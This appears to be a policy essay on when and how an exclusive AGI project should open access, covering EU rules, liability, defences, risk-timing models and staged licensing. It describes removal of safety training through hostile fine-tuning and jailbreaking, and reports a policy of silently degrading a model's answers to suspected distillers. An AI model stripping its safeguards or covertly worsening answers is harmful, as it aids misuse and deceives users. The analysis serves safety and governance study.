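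The EU's rules might cover more cases of safeguard removal than the one-third computing limit suggests. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the underlying question is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The one-third limit only creates a presumption. A regulator could argue that removing the safeguards from a dangerous model significantly changes its systemic risk, however little computing power this took. But the Commission's summary describes the computing limit as the specific test, so a company that fine-tuned below it would have a good defence. The guidelines also aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the AI Act authoritatively.

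Mayer Brown (2026) dates guidelines on the same subject to 18 July 2026, a year later than the other accounts do. This is probably a mistake, but anyone relying on the one-third limit should check for a new version.

Even someone who crosses the limit usually has to document only the modification, including any new training data. But ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* states that if the original model posed a systemic risk, the modifier takes on all the duties for such models, including assessing risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model against theft. A large company that retrains a frontier model would therefore face substantial obligations, but most people who remove safeguards would not.

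The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. In some of them, it asked developers how they protect their models and monitor use after release. These questions bear on whether people who want to remove safeguards can get the weights, but it is too early to know how strictly the office will judge the answers.

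Victims may also be able to sue. According to Gomes, the EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes those who deploy modified models liable for defective products. A security firm that had removed a model's refusals would have a strong reason to keep its copy secure. But victims can sue only after the damage, and only if they can identify who caused it. A company worth €1 billion can lose at most €1 billion, even if it causes €1 trillion of damage, so it has too little reason to prevent the larger disaster. Gomes accepts that liability largely fails to address non-commercial misuse.

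States that shelter people who remove safeguards require a different response. MIRI lists trade restrictions, visa bans and, in emergencies or after other methods have failed, narrow cyber or military attacks on facilities that are developing superintelligence. These measures suit a data centre that takes months to train a model, but they make little sense against a fine-tuning run that finished before anyone knew about it. A state might still face sanctions for refusing to arrest the people responsible.

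### Defending the targets instead

If removers get past all these controls, defenders may still be able to stop their attacks. Narayanan and Kapoor would rely mainly on defences at the point of attack, such as email scanners that block phishing messages whether a person or an AI wrote them. They make a similar argument about biological weapons, since information about pathogens is already on the internet and the hard parts are obtaining materials, growing cells and spreading the result. Most of a terrorist's questions would concern ordinary biology, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering questions to be sure of never helping. Controls on dangerous materials could stop a terrorist who used any model, or none.

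This assessment of the biological risk dates from 2024. MIRI notes that AI companies have since begun to say they can't rule out that their models could substantially help novices with biological and chemical weapons. A model that guided someone through the laboratory work would make the practical steps easier, though the person would still need the materials.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow some exceptions. They think models should refuse to produce child sexual abuse material, for example, because it is harmful whatever anyone does with it. They also admit that defences outside the model place a heavy burden on everyone else. For instance, people can no longer trust a video just because it looks real, and have to learn other ways to check it.

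Narayanan and Kapoor would also change the purpose of attacking models in tests. Since any model can help with some misuse, they think testers should find out what attackers will soon be able to do, so that others can prepare. They want outsiders to lead this work, because a developer has little reason to look for dangerous uses that it can't prevent. Governments could take the same approach when searching for the worst modification of the project's model. Even if the model failed the test, hospitals, banks and laboratories could learn from the successful attacks what to defend against.

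*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) describes how a society could organise such preparation. The society would identify and assess a risk, look for possible responses, carry out the best ones and measure whether they work. The paper calls a society resilient if it can keep repeating this cycle.

The measurement would give governments something to check before opening. For example, if they decide that companies selling made-to-order DNA should screen every order for dangerous sequences, they could send test orders to all the suppliers and count how many get through. If one supplier in twenty fails, a determined attacker may need only to find that supplier, so an average success rate of 95 per cent could offer almost no protection.

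Bernardi and colleagues warn that the cycle is harder to complete for AI because it changes quickly, may have very large effects and sometimes causes harm indirectly. Exclusivity could help with the speed of change. While only the project is allowed to build more capable models, the people responsible for defences have more time to prepare and a better idea of what is coming.

MIRI doubts that adaptation can be enough, and its conditions for lifting restrictions include strong misuse controls. Scher and colleagues expect AI to help create some weapons that are cheap to use and practically impossible to defend against, possibly including biological weapons. Even where defenders would eventually win, they may be too slow at first. Operators might eventually secure all critical computer systems, but AI could become able to attack those systems first. Superintelligence might also enable new technologies,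 such as advanced nanotechnology or new methods of psychological manipulation.

Scher and colleagues consider it overwhelmingly likely that at least one new technology will be both catastrophic and too difficult to defend against. They give no estimate for any particular technology, but small chances add up across technologies, as they do across adopters. To use invented numbers, if ten dangerous technologies each had an independent 10 per cent chance of being too difficult to defend against, the chance of at least one would be about 65 per cent. Their claim is about superintelligence, so it is weaker if governments open the field to adopters at a much lower level of capability.

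The record of existing defences partly supports both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor say email filters have become pretty good over a couple of decades. The filters' designers could learn from an enormous number of attacks that each did limited damage. Public defences can probably protect against people who remove safeguards to commit fraud or ordinary cybercrime, because those attacks will also be frequent and survivable. Nobody could learn to stop an engineered pandemic in the same way, since the first failure might kill millions of people.

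An exclusive project could shorten the period in which attackers have the advantage by using its own model, before opening to others, to find and repair weaknesses in the computer systems of power grids, hospitals and banks. This could greatly reduce the danger from adopters who remove safeguards to carry out cyberattacks. It would help much less against a pathogen for which nobody had a vaccine, so governments would still need to keep these adopters from gaining the ability to make one.

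## What a stricter standard costs, and opening in stages

Governments that don't trust these defences can postpone opening. If they open too early, an adopter may cause a catastrophe with a system that only the project would otherwise have had. Keeping the monopoly too long also does harm, and a stricter standard makes such a delay more likely because the proof takes longer to produce or is never produced.

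Opening too early is usually harder to correct than opening too late. Governments that wait too long can still open later, but they can't recall weights they have published. This is a reason for caution, but waiting can also do permanent damage. People may die before a treatment reaches them, and a project with a twenty-year monopoly may be too powerful for anyone to break up.

### What a long monopoly could cost

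MacAskill tentatively favours an international project, but in his note for Forethought he lists abuse of concentrated power and reduced innovation among its drawbacks compared with regulated private companies. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* concludes that centralising would probably do more harm than good because it concentrates power, but calls this very uncertain.

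Power might be hardest to take back after an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own improvement. According to Forethought's *AGI and World Government*, the first project to build AGI could then determine what happens to the world. It might choose to return power to others, for example by publishing its models, but a treaty that promised opening might be unenforceable by then.

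Scher and colleagues answer a similar worry about their proposed halt. They concede that governments could abuse its monitoring powers, but think the present course is more dangerous because it might leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. Their argument defends a halt during which nobody builds a superintelligence. An exclusive project might build one, so it would need other protections against abuse.

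A monopoly could also make safety research less varied. Hausenloy and colleagues expect their consortium to attract the world's best researchers, while safety researchers elsewhere work on fundamental problems. Konwinski argues in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that safety depends on error correction, which requires many people who can openly challenge assumptions. He adds that researchers with smaller budgets may find alignment methods that the leading laboratories overlook. Konwinski, who is campaigning for an open research commons, is writing about private companies, but his argument seems to apply even more strongly to a single project.

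Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggests that a project run by the US government give each approach to alignment its own team, since nobody knows which will work. This would be a partial remedy, because the teams would still share leaders, secrecy rules and probably the same models, so they could all miss the same problem.

The lost benefits could be enormous. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) points out that about 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases that superintelligence might cure. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and would have about 1,400 if superintelligence kept their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching it immediately would then raise their life expectancy even if the chance of it killing everyone were as high as 97 per cent. If superintelligence gave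 people an average of only 60 more years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

These figures count only people who are already alive, not the future generations that extinction would prevent. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the accelerationism he sees in the paper abhorrent. Bostrom's argument is also about launching superintelligence, not about who may build it. An exclusive project could develop cures itself and share them, so people would lose only the benefits that outside developers would have added or delivered sooner.

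Secret projects may become both easier and more tempting. If computing needs keep falling threefold a year, a secret project that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 41 in five years, too few for inspectors to find reliably. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was equivalent to around two years of ordinary progress.

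They acknowledge that leaders may eventually have to weigh the risk that a covert project builds superintelligence against the risk of ending the agreement and building it themselves. Leaders with an exclusive project could also tell it to move faster. That project might then finish first, but it would have to give up some of the caution that justified the monopoly.

### When another year is worth the wait

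A simple rule for deciding when to open is to wait another year as long as the expected fall in the risk of opening exceeds the risk added by another year of exclusivity. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) derives a version of this rule for deploying superintelligence.

Suppose that each year of exclusivity adds 1 percentage point of catastrophic risk. All the figures here are invented. If another year would cut the risk of opening from 10 to 8 per cent, governments should wait, because waiting removes 2 points of risk and adds 1. If the year after that would cut it only from 8 to 7.5 per cent, they should open, because waiting would remove half a point and add 1. The exact calculation also favours opening at that stage, since it leaves a 92 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe, while waiting leaves 0.99 × 0.925, or about 91.6 per cent.

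The same arithmetic applies to a stricter standard. Suppose honest teams could pass a trial now, when opening carries a 10 per cent risk, but a proof that covers adopters who remove safeguards would take nine more years. Waiting would add about 8.6 per cent of risk, so it would be worthwhile only if the stricter proof brought the risk of opening below about 1.5 per cent.

It is hard to decide what to include in the yearly risk. The figure should cover a seizure of power, a covert project and an accident with the project's own system. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, notes that pausing development removes the danger of advancing to a stronger model but not the danger of running the current one. Governments might also want to count lost benefits. About 0.8 per cent of the world's population dies each year, or 170,000 people a day, but outside developers could prevent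 only some of those deaths.

It is even less certain how fast the risk of opening will fall, because nobody has measured how much protection a year of safety research provides. In Gan's main example, researchers must make the final model about 57 times less dangerous to meet a limit on monthly risk. This takes at least 17 months if they devote all their computing power to safety, and would take more than 14 years if their work were only a tenth as productive. Gan models the pace of one laboratory, using the AI Futures Project's judgements rather than measurements, but a monopoly's regulators would face the same uncertainty.

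Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after researchers get the actual system to study, and to slow down after a year or so. If he is right, the last years spent trying to meet a strict standard would be the least productive. He also recommends that, instead of waiting a fixed time, developers launch sooner if tests go well and later if they don't. The tests in his model usually can't distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one, so even this policy would leave a lot of doubt.

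The rule is also short-sighted. If the risk of opening would fall from 8 to 7.5 per cent next year and then to 3 per cent after a breakthrough, waiting two years would be worthwhile, even though the first year's fall alone would not justify the delay.

A more serious problem arises if no method can ever satisfy the strict standard. Suppose opening carries a 60 per cent risk because removers can strip any safeguard, and research can't reduce it. Waiting another year would add 1 point of risk and gain nothing, so a government following the rule would open immediately despite that risk. A government following the strict standard would never open, and after fifty years its accumulated risk would be nearly 40 per cent.

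To choose between them, governments would have to compare opening now with never opening. If the yearly risk stays at 1 per cent for ever, a catastrophe eventually becomes almost certain, and in Binder's model any gamble that could end the danger is better than waiting. But if better institutions reduce the yearly risk by a tenth each year, the total risk over all future years is only about 10 per cent. Permanent exclusivity would then be much safer than opening at 60 per cent. Similarly, in Bostrom's model, never launching is best when the initial risk is extremely high and safety research makes almost no progress.

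### Admitting adopters in stages

Governments could avoid some of this dilemma by opening in stages, so that a strict standard delays only the steps that need it.

| Stage | Who gains access | What the standard should assume | Whether governments can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised use | Customers who use the project's model remotely | Some will try to trick the model, but they can't change its weights | Yes, by closing accounts |
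| Licensed developers | Vetted teams, mostly honest adopters and cost-cutters | Some will make mistakes or skip costly steps, and thieves may target them | Partly, by withdrawing licences |
| Unlicensed developers | Anyone able to train such a system | Some will leave out safeguards or remove them | With great difficulty |
| Public release of weights | Anyone able to run or modify the model | A skilled remover will strip the safeguards and share the result | No |

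Supervised use doesn't require a replication, because outsiders don't apply the method. It would instead require showing that the model resists jailbreaking and that the project's staff can detect misuse. Before licensing developers, governments would want successful trials with honest teams and with teams under commercial pressure.

They would have to assume that some people will remove safeguards before admitting unlicensed developers. Tamper resistance can't restrain people who train their own models, so part of the evidence would have to come from controls on computing power and from public defences. Governments would also need to ban unlicensed developers from publishing their weights, or the third stage could quickly lead to the fourth.

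Opening in stages would reduce the benefits lost through exclusivity, since hospitals could use the project's model long before anyone published its weights. It would do less to reduce the concentration of power, because the project would still decide who gets access in the early stages.

Some existing proposals contain parts of such a plan. MacAskill's draft treaty for Forethought has separate rules for remote access, approved training and the release of weights, but does not arrange them as steps towards ending the monopoly. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, proposes raising the limit on developers' training compute in steps. Governments could combine this with the four stages, for example by licensing developers to build moderately capable models while the project keeps the most capable ones under supervised use.

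### A three-tier proposal

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, describe graduated access in more detail. They divide AI systems into three tiers:

- AI for Learning has limited capability, and anyone may download it.
- AI for Exploration is for researchers and businesses, who face stricter identity checks and monitoring as capability rises.
- Full-Scale Frontier AI is available only to vetted organisations, which can't download the weights freely and whose use leaves a record.

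An independent body would rate each system on its capability, autonomy, field of use, and purpose and safety record. The highest rating would decide the system's tier, so a developer couldn't get a dangerous system into the lowest tier by calling it educational.

Toh and Jain sort systems into tiers by how dangerous they are, but give no schedule for moving a system to a more open tier. The public would never get the weights of a model that still counted as frontier AI. Governments would have to add conditions for each move before they could use the tiers as a plan for ending exclusivity.

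Their standard for published weights does cover people who remove safeguards. They say the test that matters for any such release is whether its safeguards survive hostile fine-tuning. If testers can remove a system's safeguards, the system gets the narrowest access its tier allows or moves provisionally to a stricter tier until the developer supplies better evidence.

The evidence supports Toh and Jain's account of the problem better than their solution. They rely largely on 2023 experiments, including one in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200. The models in those experiments are old, but the later TamperBench results agree. Neither set of experiments tests whether a tiered system would work. Toh and Jain report no trial of one, and they describe their curves relating access to capability as illustrative. Their mathematics requires access to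 narrow as risk rises, but they don't specify by how much. Their claim that tiers would be far safer than unrestricted release is plausible for frontier models, but they haven't demonstrated it.

### Leaks and irreversible releases

Toh and Jain admit that weights leak and that some developers will publish models whatever the rules. They expect tiers to make the spread of frontier models more expensive and less frequent, not to stop it. A single theft could suddenly move a model from supervised use to something like public release, before anyone had tested it for that stage. Some capability could also leak without a theft, because customers can train their own models on the answers they receive. Konwinski reports that Anthropic adopted a policy that could silently worsen its model's answers to users who appeared to be doing this, but reversed it after criticism.

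The standard for an early stage should therefore take account of leaks. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a public copy of a model would carry a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe. A 5 per cent chance of a leak from licensed developers would add 1 percentage point to the risk of that stage. A 50 per cent chance would add 10 points, and governments should then test the model almost as strictly as if they were publishing it. They could also reduce the danger by licensing fewer developers or requiring better security.

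The objection that access cannot be recalled is strong against the last stage, public release, but weaker against the earlier ones. While the project hosts a model, it can limit use, correct faults or withdraw the model. A government can also withdraw a developer's licence, although it can't make the staff forget the method or be certain that no copies remain. A staged plan should not promise eventual public release, because some models may never be safe enough to release.

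Experience at one stage can help governments decide about the next, but they would learn little about developers who could not pass the vetting from a clean record among those who did. Finke regards a lack of incidents as only weak evidence that relaxing limits is safe. He also warns that someone who wants to keep the limits could cause incidents on purpose.

### Who decides, and who has to prove what

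The people who set the standard may profit from delay. Under MacAskill's draft, member countries share the project's profits in proportion to their investment, and their votes depend on the same shares. They would therefore have a financial reason to keep rivals out, and even an honest official might find it easy to ask for another test. The United States, with 52 per cent, could block a release of weights by itself.

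Would-be developers have the opposite incentive. Finke expects companies to work hard to meet the formal conditions for relaxing limits, whether or not this makes AI safer. Would-be developers may also accept more risk than humanity should. In Binder's model, if the risk of deployment falls by a constant share *a* each year and the annual background risk is *h*, the best time to deploy is when the remaining risk falls to *h*/(*a* + *h*). With *a* at 10 per cent and *h* at 0.1 per cent, this is about 1 per cent. A government that put its own chance of destruction at 1 per cent a year would deploy when the remaining risk was about 9 per cent.

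Binder concludes that publishing a safety technique can increase total danger if it reduces the risk enough to tempt self-interested actors to deploy AI, but not enough to make deployment good for humanity. Publishing the project's alignment method could have this effect, so governments should agree on an acceptable level of risk instead of leaving each adopter to choose its own.

Past treaties offer little guidance on how to end such a monopoly. Finke examined arms-control and environmental agreements, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris Agreement, and found none with specific criteria for ending the treaty altogether. They mainly set out how a country may withdraw before the treaty has achieved its purpose.

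Finke recommends a five-year agreement to limit training. During that time, a new organisation would propose the conditions for relaxing the limit, but the member states would have to accept them, so the organisation couldn't impose a standard that was too strict or too lax. If the states failed to agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Countries that wanted to keep the limit would have to persuade the others. Under the MIRI draft, anyone who wants change has to persuade the US and China, because both have a veto.

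Hastings-Woodhouse also puts the burden of proof on those who want to proceed. Her project would need an affirmative safety case at formal checkpoints before moving to the next stage of development. A board of technical experts would have binding authority over key decisions, and the team that measured risks would be separate from the people who managed them. A similar board could decide on opening, provided its members had no share in the project's profits and no plans to build a rival system.

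It seems reasonable to assign the burden of proof according to how easily governments can undo each step. After an agreed date, anyone who wants to delay supervised use or licensing should have to show that another year of delay would remove more risk than it added. Governments might be unable to correct a mistake in unlicensed development or public release, so anyone who wants to proceed with either should have to prove that it is safe enough.

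Governments would need to settle these rules before the project had much power. Once it has a decisive lead, its members may have little reason to accept new rules that would end their advantage. Hastings-Woodhouse advises leaders to plan from the beginning for the period after AGI, and that plan should include the conditions for opening.
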